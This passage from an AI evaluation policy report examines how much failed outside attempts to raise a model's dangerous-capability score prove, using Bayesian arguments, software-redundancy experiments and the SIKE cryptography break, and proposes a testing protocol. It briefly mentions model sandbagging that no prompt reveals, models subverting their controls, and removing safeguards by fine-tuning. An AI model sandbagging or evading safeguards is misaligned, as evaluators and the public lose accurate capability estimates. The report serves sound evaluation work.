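| 0.2 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The prior matters little when the teams are strong. A critic who starts with a 0.8 probability that a gap exists needs only one more failure than a reader who starts at 0.5 if each team has a power of 0.8, but six more if each has a power of 0.2. Seven teams with a power of 0.2 would all miss a gap 21% of the time, so their failures together provide about as much evidence as one failure by a team with a power of 0.8. One thorough attempt is therefore the better choice if it costs less than seven quick ones.

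The formula needs only a small change when teams have different powers. If their powers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability that all three miss a real gap is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.28, and three failures lower the probability of a gap from 0.5 to 0.22.

Mistakes about power compound over several attempts. A reader who assumes that each of five teams had a power of 0.5 will conclude from their failures that the probability of a gap is only 0.03. If their true power was 0.3, the correct probability is 0.14, nearly five times as high.

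### An estimate that doesn't need the teams' power

Most challengers have never measured their power on planted capabilities, so a reader may have no figure to put into the formula. The mathematics of records gives a probability without that figure. A record is a result higher than all earlier ones. Suppose every team's score, including the developer's, is a random draw from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. After n attempts, the next score is as likely as any of the others to be the highest of the n + 1, so it sets a record with probability 1/(n + 1). Krug's *Records in a changing world* explains that this holds for any continuous distribution.

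The next team's chance of beating the developer's score falls to 5% only after 19 attempts, counting the developer's own and 18 failed challenges. A few failures are weak evidence, because by the same rule a typical developer, one no better than its challengers, stays ahead of three of them with probability 1/4. If a reader initially thinks it equally likely that the developer is typical and that no such team could beat its score, three failures lower the probability that it is typical from 0.5 to 0.2. A single failure by a challenger with a power of 0.75 would have the same effect.

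The 5% applies only to the next team. If m more teams try after the first n attempts, the probability that at least one of them beats the old record is m/(n + m). After 19 attempts, 19 more would have a 50% chance of producing a higher score, and 1,000 more would have a 98% chance. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer should expect the number of further attempts to be closer to 1,000 than to 19.

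The rule can easily handle teams that make unequal numbers of attempts, because Krug also gives a version for several draws arriving together. A developer that tried ten complete set-ups and reported the best has made ten draws. Against three challengers with one draw each, it has a 10 in 13 (77%) chance of staying ahead, even if its score is nowhere near the ceiling. But if the challengers are also less skilled at hacking, their scores come from a lower distribution and the rule no longer applies, so even 18 failures could be due to their lack of skill.

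Ties also make failures weaker evidence. *Rounding Effects in Record Statistics*, a 2012 paper, shows that rounding reduces the number of new records by turning some into ties. Scores on the invented 50-task test move in steps of two percentage points. In an extreme case, every team solves either 14 or 15 tasks with equal probability. Three challengers as good as the developer would then all fail to beat its score 56% of the time, compared with 25% if ties were impossible.

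Improving methods have the opposite effect, because later teams have an advantage. Krug describes a model in which scores drift steadily upwards and the chance of a new record eventually levels off. For one common type of distribution, it levels off at 1 − e^(−c/b), where c is the improvement per attempt and b measures how spread out the scores are. If c is a tenth of b, each new attempt has about a 10% chance of setting a record, however many have already failed. Olympic records are also broken more often than the simple rule predicts. The statistician Yang estimated that the population supplying the athletes grew by about 8% between Games, and concluded that this growth was too small to explain the difference.

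Readers can check for such improvement by listing all the attempts by date and counting the records, meaning scores that beat every earlier one. If later teams were no better than earlier ones, 20 attempts should produce about 3.6 records, counting the first score. Eight records would be strong evidence that later teams had better methods or more skill, and the 1/(n + 1) rule would then understate the next team's chance of setting a record.

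*Records in the classical and quantum standard map* (2015) points out that the rule follows from symmetry, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely, so the scores don't need to be independent. Teams that all lack the same tool can still meet this condition. The next team from the same group will probably lack the tool too, so 1/(n + 1) is still correct for that team. It isn't correct for an attacker who has the tool, and it gives no limit on how high that attacker could score.

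### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes independence, and software engineers have tested a similar assumption. In N-version programming, several people write the same program from the same specification without talking to one another. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on one input in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's slat and flap control system used two separately written programs.

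*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of this idea. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for an anti-missile system. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor by checking 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, but they could consult any reference books.

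Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of 200 for each version, so that common tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 versions on a million new inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of another program that had gone through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed at once. If the failures had been independent, about 127 such inputs would have been expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data. Knight and Leveson's statistical test put the observed number about 100 standard deviations above the expected one.

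Some of the students made the same mistakes without any contact with each other. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared at both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with other programs.

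Using three versions still helped a lot. In groups of three, a majority failed on about 0.004% of inputs, while single versions failed on an average of 0.07%. If failures had been independent, the majority would have failed on around 0.0001%. Redundancy therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 17, rather than the several hundred expected under independence.

### The dispute over the experiment

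The strongest objections came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They called the development process casual, the 200 acceptance tests inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In a later UCLA experiment with stricter rules, programmers found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

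In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed far less often than those in an earlier UCLA experiment, 0.07% of the time on average compared with 27%. They admit this comparison may be unfair, because the earlier inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. A better point is that the later UCLA study didn't test whether failures were statistically independent. Counting identical faults can't show whether they were, because two different faults may make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson found many such cases in their own data.

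Knight and Leveson also cite a NASA-led experiment in which people at four universities wrote 20 programs, using a method close to the one at UCLA. That team, which included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. The reply gives only one side of the argument, but this replication is hard to dismiss as the result of careless students. The critics could still be right that a stricter process would make shared failures less common. Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had yet run a controlled experiment to show it.

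Later failures may be weaker evidence than earlier ones. In the UCLA study, testing after acceptance found only five more faults, and two of those were identical. Faults that survive testing may tend to be common mistakes that few people notice. By the same reasoning, if a competent developer and several challengers have missed a gap, the next team will probably miss it too.

### Why separate teams fail together

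The theory was already available when Knight and Leveson published. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) start from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. For each input, let d be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs written separately by randomly chosen programmers both fail on that input with probability d². The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of d² over all inputs, which exceeds the square of the average d by the variance of d. The two programs therefore fail independently overall only if every input is equally hard.

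They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected of independent coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on about 0.02% of inputs, and the designers want a majority of versions to fail together on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but 17 are needed if difficulty varies over a range that Eckhardt and Lee consider reasonable.

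The model applies to challengers if gaps replace inputs and d becomes the chance that a team misses a particular gap, 1 − p. The probability that all n teams miss the gap is then the average of (1 − p)^n over all the gaps that might exist. Unless every gap is equally hard to find, this probability is higher than the one the simple formula gives for the same average power.

Challengers have one advantage over N-version programs, because only one team has to find a gap to reveal it. Extra challengers can therefore help with any gap they have some chance of finding. An N-version program needs a majority of its versions to be right, so adding versions doesn't help with inputs that more than half of all programmers get wrong, and can even make the system less reliable.

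### One hundred and fifteen failures instead of five

How much this matters depends on how unequal the gaps are. Most gaps could be either easy or hard for nearly everybody. A missing command line might be easy, and a strange prompt that nobody has thought of might be hard. The Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution has this shape. Its average power is 0.5, but about a fifth of gaps have a power below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9.

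Under this distribution, the first team misses a real gap with probability 1/2. If it does, the second team misses with probability 3/4, the third with 5/6, and so on. All five of the first five teams miss with probability

1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 × 9/10 = 0.246.

With a prior of 0.5, five failures leave a 0.20 probability that a gap exists. If teams had a power of 0.5 against every gap, the figure would be 0.03. Average power is the same in both cases, but when power varies between gaps, the first few failures mostly rule out the easy ones. A sixth team has an average power of only 1/12, or about 0.08, against the gaps that five teams have missed.

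Alternatively, a fifth of gaps might be beyond every method challengers currently use. If the ceiling covers only methods known by a certain date, some of these don't count as gaps, but they matter to a reader who wants to know what people could do with the model in two years. The table compares the three cases, all with an average power of 0.5 and a prior of 0.5. In the last column, teams have a power of 0.625 against the gaps they can find.

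| Failures | Every gap has a power of 0.5 | Power varies as Beta(0.5, 0.5) | A fifth of gaps beyond all current methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 20 | less than 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 115 | less than 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

A single failure does not distinguish the three cases. Getting the probability of a gap below 0.05 takes five failures if all gaps are equally hard and 115 if they vary as Beta(0.5, 0.5). If a fifth of gaps are out of reach, no number of failures is enough. Every team misses those gaps, so the probability that all teams fail when there is a gap never drops below 0.2, and the probability of a gap never drops below 0.2 / 1.2, or about 0.17. Possible sandbagging that no prompt can reveal sets a similar lower limit.

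A developer would like to use the column with the smallest numbers, but it would need evidence that its challengers' failures are close to independent, and that evidence is hard to gather. Five independent teams, each with a power of 0.5, would all miss only about 3% of gaps. If all five tried to find the same 100 planted capabilities, they would jointly miss about three, which is too few for a precise estimate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, make a stronger version of this point about aircraft software, where the acceptable failure rates are so low that no practical experiment could establish independence.

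Disproving independence takes much less evidence. If the five teams jointly missed 20 of the 100 planted capabilities, the 3% figure would clearly be wrong. Organisers who test several challengers should therefore give them the same planted capabilities and record which ones each team misses, since separate success rates would not show the overlap.

### Different methods or more teams

Eckhardt and Lee assume that programmers all come from one population, but a developer can choose challengers from several. In a made-up example, half the possible gaps come from a poor scaffold and half from a lack of further training. Scaffold specialists have a power of 0.9 to detect the first kind and 0.1 to detect the second, and fine-tuning specialists have the reverse. Each team has an average power of 0.5.

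Two scaffold teams both miss a scaffold gap 1% of the time and a training gap 81% of the time, so they miss 41% of all gaps. A scaffold team and a fine-tuning team both miss either kind of gap 9% of the time. With a prior of 0.5, the probability of a gap is 0.29 after two scaffold teams fail and 0.08 after the mixed pair fails. The developer would need 17 scaffold teams to do as well as the mixed pair.

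The mixed pair even does better than two independent teams with a power of 0.5, which would together miss 25% of gaps, because gaps that are hard for one specialist are easy for the other. So a developer that already has a scaffold team should usually spend its next month's budget on people with a different approach, even if they are somewhat weaker on average. In this example, adding a fine-tuning team with a power of only 0.5 against training gaps and 0.1 against scaffold gaps would reduce the joint miss rate to 27%, compared with 41% for a second scaffold team.

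It isn't always obvious which differences matter. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Five agent products, 23 underlying models and three programming languages were used to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

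Shape of Code also counted joint failures within each language and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. If those counts come from the same runs, almost every input that caused a joint failure did so in all three languages, so changing the language added almost no useful diversity. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to especially difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which was the same for every agent regardless of company or model.

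The practical benefit was still substantial. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. But the average fell only threefold, even though there was nominally far more variety than among the students of 1986.

Challengers also receive the same task instructions, and often the same API, token limit and deadline. If the instructions are ambiguous, or the API hides the model's reasoning, five teams from five countries may all lose points for the same reason, as Palisade's three agents may have done in its second hacking contest. Giving one team access to the weights, or ten times the budget, could be more informative than adding four more teams under the usual conditions.

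Helping every team improve can also make the teams more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies this tradeoff in programs, where testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. A developer faces the same tradeoff when it decides whether to share its elicitation methods. Teams that have these methods will rarely fail because they lack a known technique, but they may all start from the developer's assumptions. One solution is to let some teams look for their own approach before the developer gives them advice.

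### Eleven years of failed attacks on SIKE

Cryptography is a harder test, because cryptographers often have little to rely on except failed attacks. Nobody has proved that the common encryption schemes are hard to break. People trust a scheme partly because many capable researchers have tried to break it and failed.

SIKE was one such scheme. It let two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection and was meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. It was based on SIDH, a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. A 2021 conference talk, *The Cost to Break SIKE*, described SIDH as having a "very solid security history for its young age". The best known attack was a general search that would take far too long to be practical. On 5 July 2022, SIKE advanced to the fourth round of a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, to choose encryption that resists quantum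 computers.

Within four weeks, Castryck and Decru (2022) had broken SIKE in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. Their program recovered a key at the lowest security level in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. The highest level took less than 21 hours, so longer keys offered no practical protection.

The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before SIDH existed. Earlier attackers hadn't thought to use that part of mathematics. If ten more groups had repeated the general search and failed, users would have learned almost nothing about this weakness. They could have learned more from one person who knew Kani's work and thought to apply it.

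Just before they published, Castryck and Decru learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were working on related ideas. After 11 years, two groups were approaching the same weakness at the same time. Once a field develops a useful approach, several teams may succeed at nearly the same time, even though all the earlier ones failed.

Experts disagree about whether there was any warning. In a press report reprinted by StatNano (2022), the cryptographer Chris Peikert described "essentially no progress for 11 to 12 years", followed by a total break. But Bernstein (2021), another cryptographer, had warned in the spring of 2021 that recent attacks had eliminated a huge part of the range of settings SIKE might have used. Those attacks exploited extra curve points that the two users have to exchange, and Castryck and Decru's attack relies on the same information.

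The two accounts are compatible if Peikert meant attacks on SIKE's actual settings. In a 2023 talk, Castryck and Decru listed earlier attacks on related versions, including a version with unbalanced settings and one in which a user keeps the same key for a long time. Someone who counted only attempts against SIKE itself would have recorded a series of failures and missed these partial successes. Challengers who can't beat a score should report methods that helped on some tasks or with a similar model, because a later team may be able to extend them.

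### McEliece after 44 years

Classic McEliece advanced to the same round of the NIST contest on the same day as SIKE. It is a modern version of a scheme that Robert McEliece published in 1978. In 2008, researchers showed that a cluster of ordinary computers could break the small keys he originally suggested, but the attack was impractical against larger keys. When SIKE was broken, the basic design of McEliece's scheme had survived for 44 years, and no comparable break is publicly known.

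The two records can be roughly compared by counting each year of public analysis as one failed attempt. The chance that an attempt finds a practical attack, if one exists, is unknown but assumed to be the same every year, with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. A reader who began with a 0.5 probability that such an attack existed would have lowered it to about 0.14 for SIKE after 11 years and about 0.08 for McEliece after 44. In this model, the probability that every attempt misses a real weakness falls roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so four times as much scrutiny only halves it.

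If the same reader had assumed independent years with a power of 0.5, the figure for SIKE would have been about 0.0005, and the break would have been an extraordinary coincidence. It is much more plausible that the years weren't independent, because people spent most of them using similar methods. The break doesn't prove that 0.14 was right, since a single event can't establish a probability, and SIKE is in this comparison because it broke.

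Years are also a crude measure of effort. More researchers may have worked on SIKE in its last five years than in its first five, and nobody knows how many gave up without publishing. McEliece's longer record is stronger evidence partly because it spans several generations of researchers with different training. If the same small group had repeated the same attack for 44 years, the extra time would have added little.

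Cryptographers also have better conditions than most challengers. Anyone can read the full design of a scheme and attack it for as long as they like, and a successful attack is usually easy to verify and makes the attackers famous. The outsiders in the invented hacking case had two weeks and limited access. If cryptographers could miss a complete break during 11 years of open analysis, outsiders making a handful of two-week attempts could easily miss a prompt or training method that doubles a model's score.

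The SIKE comparison is less worrying when the gap has a more ordinary cause, such as a clumsy scaffold. SIKE's security rested on one mathematical structure, and breaking it took one particular idea. A clumsy scaffold usually leaves several ways to gain part of the missing score, as it did in Palisade's work on InterCode-CTF, and five capable teams are unlikely to miss all of them. Their failures could therefore justify considerable confidence that a bad scaffold didn't cause the developer's 30%, but would do little to rule out a single undiscovered trick.

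## What a standard for outside attempts could require

Failed attempts always leave some doubt, so whoever decides about a model's release has to settle how much is acceptable. That depends partly on the safety margin, the distance between the reported score and the level treated as dangerous. If 50% counts as dangerous on a hacking test, and one model scores 10% and another 45%, an elicitation gap of 40 points would put the first at the danger level, while a gap of only 5 would do so for the second.

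An outside team of moderate ability might have a power of 0.8 against the 40-point gap but only 0.2 against the 5-point gap, which is two or three tasks out of 50. For simplicity, suppose each model has either exactly that gap or none, and a reader starts with a probability of 0.2 for the large gap and 0.5 for the small one. If the team beats neither score, the probability of the large gap falls to 0.05, but that of the small gap falls only to 0.44. The team's work, though equally careful in both cases, gives useful reassurance about the first model and very little about the second.

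Even a 40-point margin can be too narrow. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests rose from a reported 0.05 to 1.00 with Naptime and more tries. But gaps that large should be rarer when a developer has already tried the well-known techniques. Stein-Perlman has argued that weak elicitation can be acceptable if the developer keeps a large enough margin, but he adds that fine-tuning, written reasoning and basic tools can raise scores so much that developers more or less have to use them.

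The margin also has to last until somebody tests the model again. If better methods add 10 points a year, a 40-point margin lasts four years and a 5-point margin lasts six months.

The acceptable probability of danger depends on the stakes. Let P be the probability that the ceiling reaches the danger level, H the harm that would follow, and K the burden of the precautions that would prevent it, with H and K measured in the same units. Without precautions, the expected harm is P × H, so the precautions are worthwhile whenever P is above K/H. That limit is 0.05 if the harm would be 20 times as large as the burden, and 0.01 if it would be 100 times as large.

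After one failure, the 10% model is just under the first limit, and a second independent failure by an equally strong team would bring it just under the stricter one. The 45% model would need 14 failures to get below 0.05 and 21 to get below 0.01, even if all were independent, so its developer should probably skip the attempts and take the precautions.

### What existing texts ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* says the experts who led the drafting expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under this part of the code. Its rules on testing are in the appendices of the full text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

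Signatory developers promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", which has to match what people who might misuse the model could achieve. They also promise to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already passed or they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

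The code does not require anyone to try to beat the developer's score. Outsiders could meet its requirement by running a different test or rerunning the developer's. The code does set a rough minimum for their effort. They should get adequate access, computing budget and engineering help, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That is twice the time the outsiders had in the invented hacking case, but meeting a time minimum is little evidence of an attempt's power.

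Twenty days also looks short compared with the time an outside attacker might spend. For the separate purpose of protecting a developer's systems, the code's glossary describes outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Ten people working for three months put in 30 person-months, compared with about three person-months for three evaluators working for 20 business days.

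The code requires developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years and to show it to the EU's AI Office on request. A failed attempt that formed part of the required evaluations should therefore be on file. But under the code's transparency measure, the public summary needs only a high-level description of the results, which could easily leave out how hard the outsiders tried.

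In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Their checklist covers whether a report names the exact model version, describes the elicitation in enough detail, gives the number of runs and includes results under other conditions. It also covers whether the report states what findings would disprove its conclusions, and whether the developer registered these in advance. A challenger could use most of this information to reproduce a score.

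The standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. No checklist item calls for an outside attempt, sets a minimum strength for one or requires a developer to disclose a failed one. Under the closest item, developers report any notable disagreements over how to interpret the results, and a challenger who beats the score is much more likely to cause one than a challenger who fails.

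*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes a stricter proposal. Regulators would require developers to list the assumptions behind their safety claims, including that elicitation was adequate, and justify each one to outside experts. Development would stop if the experts found the justification inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". This sets a standard for the conclusion, but the experts review an argument and don't have to attempt a better score, so there are no failed attempts to report.

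Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify the elicitation assumption for misuse, especially if the evaluators can fine-tune the model and the public can't. For a model acting on its own, they don't see how anyone could currently justify it.

Stein-Perlman mainly asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for better tests, stronger elicitation, more openness about methods and better access for a few outside evaluators. Better access would make a serious attempt possible without requiring one. METR's 2024 guidelines come closer to requiring one than any of these texts, because they suggest that another team should ideally try to improve the score. However, they don't specify how strong that team should be.

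### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei says the evaluators would check whether a company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether its models and training are aligned with what the company intends, but he doesn't mention trying to beat a capability score.

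Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give METR this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

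With access like this, an embedded team could check whether the developer had shared its best elicitation methods. METR's earlier work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was weaker because METR had to take OpenAI's word for this.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators. The lowest tier, which for now includes the biosecurity group SecureBio, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so readers might never learn that an evaluator in that tier had beaten a score.

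METR has already used deep access, including to non-public data, to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR reached this view by reviewing Anthropic's evidence, which shows that good access can make a review informative without any attempt to beat a score.

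OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. The interpretability company Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Of the four, METR comes closest to making an outside attempt, because it can run its own elicitation experiments on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But it will be looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed rather than higher capability scores.

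Critics say that OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that nobody can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

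Talking to the developer's staff matters to a challenger because the people who ran a test often know where its set-up was weak, but they may be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

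Gyges goes further, arguing that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, its staff have close social ties to Anthropic employees, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have such ties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is paying for work by Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group.

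These are good reasons to doubt a favourable verdict from an embedded team, but weaker reasons to doubt a valid higher score, since other people can check the runs that produced it. Independence therefore matters most when an attempt fails.

### A candidate protocol

The seven steps below are this report's proposal, not an existing standard. Each is meant to fix a weakness that makes failed attempts hard to interpret.

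1. Register the attempt. Before the first run, the team tells a body outside the developer, such as a government testing institute, which model, tasks and scoring rule it will use and how many final runs it will make. A team can then neither disappear quietly nor stop at a convenient moment. McCaslin and colleagues point to advance registration in the social sciences as a precedent.
2. Reproduce the reported score. The developer hands over its set-up, and the team runs it before changing anything. If the scores don't match, both sides find out why before going on.
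3. Fix the budget and the access by naming an attacker. If the attacker could retrain the model, the team must be able to as well.
4. Measure the team's power on planted capabilities and deliberately spoiled set-ups, with the same access and time as in the real attempt. The team publishes its success rate separately for each kind of gap, with a lower bound.
5. Choose teams with different methods, such as one that specialises in scaffolds and one in fine-tuning. At least one should start work before it hears the developer's advice.
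6. Pay for success. A common pool, not the developer, pays each team a fee that covers the work, plus a bonus for a valid higher score, as Palisade's bounties did. Somebody else checks the winning runs, because a bonus also rewards lenient scoring.
7. Publish every result, task by task. A team that fails also reports which ideas helped on some tasks and whether its last few ideas were still raising the score.

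A developer with a very wide margin might need only one team and could use an old estimate of that team's power. Even then, the developer would have less reason to skip registration, reproduction and publication, because they take little effort.

### From a prior to a decision

Suppose the developer in the original hacking case follows this protocol. Its model scored 30%, and it treats 60% as dangerous. A reader first divides the possibilities by the size and cause of the gap. In this example, the prior probability that the gap is at least 30 points, which would make the model dangerous, is 0.30.

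The developer hires a scaffold team and a fine-tuning team. In the planted trials, each finds 18 of 20 gaps of its own kind, so a cautious reader gives it a power of 0.72 against that kind. If each also has a power of 0.3 against the other team's kind, and the teams work independently, both miss a large gap of either kind with probability 0.28 × 0.7, or about 0.20. They have an even chance of missing a smaller gap, and neither can find a gap that comes from perfect sandbagging or a trick nobody has thought of.

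| Possibility | Prior | Chance that both fail | After both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Gap under 30 points | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Large gap, scaffold or tools | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Large gap, further training | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Large gap, hidden from both teams | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The last three rows add up to 0.13 before rounding, so two failures under a demanding protocol have cut the probability of danger by more than half, from 0.30. A single two-week attempt by a team with a power of 0.2 against large gaps it could find, and 0.1 against smaller ones, would have cut it only to 0.27.

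Under the earlier rule, a probability of 0.13 justifies going without precautions only if the harm would be less than about eight times as great as the burden of taking them. That seems unlikely for a serious hacking capability, so this developer should take the precautions. It can still use the attempts to decide where to look next. More than a third of the remaining danger comes from causes that neither team could detect. A third team with the same skills wouldn't reduce that part, but somebody who can examine the inside of the model might.

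### Costs and objections

The most obvious objection is delay. Four weeks of testing is a long time for a company racing its competitors, and measuring a team's power takes far longer. Testing a team on 20 planted capabilities, at four weeks each, would take about a year and a half, and the models and methods would have changed by then.

A standard could instead ask for five planted capabilities of each kind. A team that found all five would have a lower bound of 0.55 on its power, compared with 0.72 for 18 out of 20. With 0.55 for both teams, the final probability in the example would be 0.17 instead of 0.13. The result is modestly weaker but takes a quarter of the work, and the teams could do the trials between releases. The real attempt can partly overlap with the developer's own tests. If the model stays on the developer's servers, some of the attempt could continue after release, but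 if the weights will be downloadable, it has to finish before release.

Computing costs seem manageable. AISI reported an average cost of about $10 per run for its 50-million-token hacking tests. At that rate, trying one set-up ten times on each of 50 tasks would cost about $5,000, and doing the same for 40 set-ups would cost about $200,000. Newer models may cost more. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide.

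Skilled people are harder to find than money. CNBC describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, without a settled source of funding. METR is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both. Requiring two qualified teams for every model might produce many weak attempts by overworked people. The few strong teams would be more useful where their result could change a decision. That excludes models far below the danger level and models so close to it that the developer should take precautions anyway.

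A successful attempt can also produce something dangerous, such as a prompt or a fine-tuned model that makes hacking much easier. The team can publish the score without the method. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving hazardous details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including that party's statement in the public report. The team can also delay publication until the developer has had time to respond. Announcing that a much higher score is possible may still encourage other people to look for the method, and the protocol can't remove that risk. Reports of failures carry less of this risk, so the need for secrecy is a weak reason to leave them out.

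Some people would rather spend the money on safeguards and assume that the dangerous capability is present. A developer that does this no longer has to prove that the model lacks the capability, and failed attempts are poor evidence of that. This is a good argument in the case of the 45% model. It is less persuasive for the 10% model, because strict safeguards also block legitimate users, and an inexpensive attempt might show that they aren't needed.

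A developer that assumes its model has the capability still needs outside attempts. The EU code requires developers to test their safeguards against attacks, including prompts and fine-tuning meant to get around them. If outsiders fail to break a safeguard, it may be strong or they may have been too weak to break it, so the developer again has to estimate their power. Users can remove many safeguards from a model with public weights by retraining it, so safeguards offer much less protection there if the developer's estimate of the capability ceiling is wrong.
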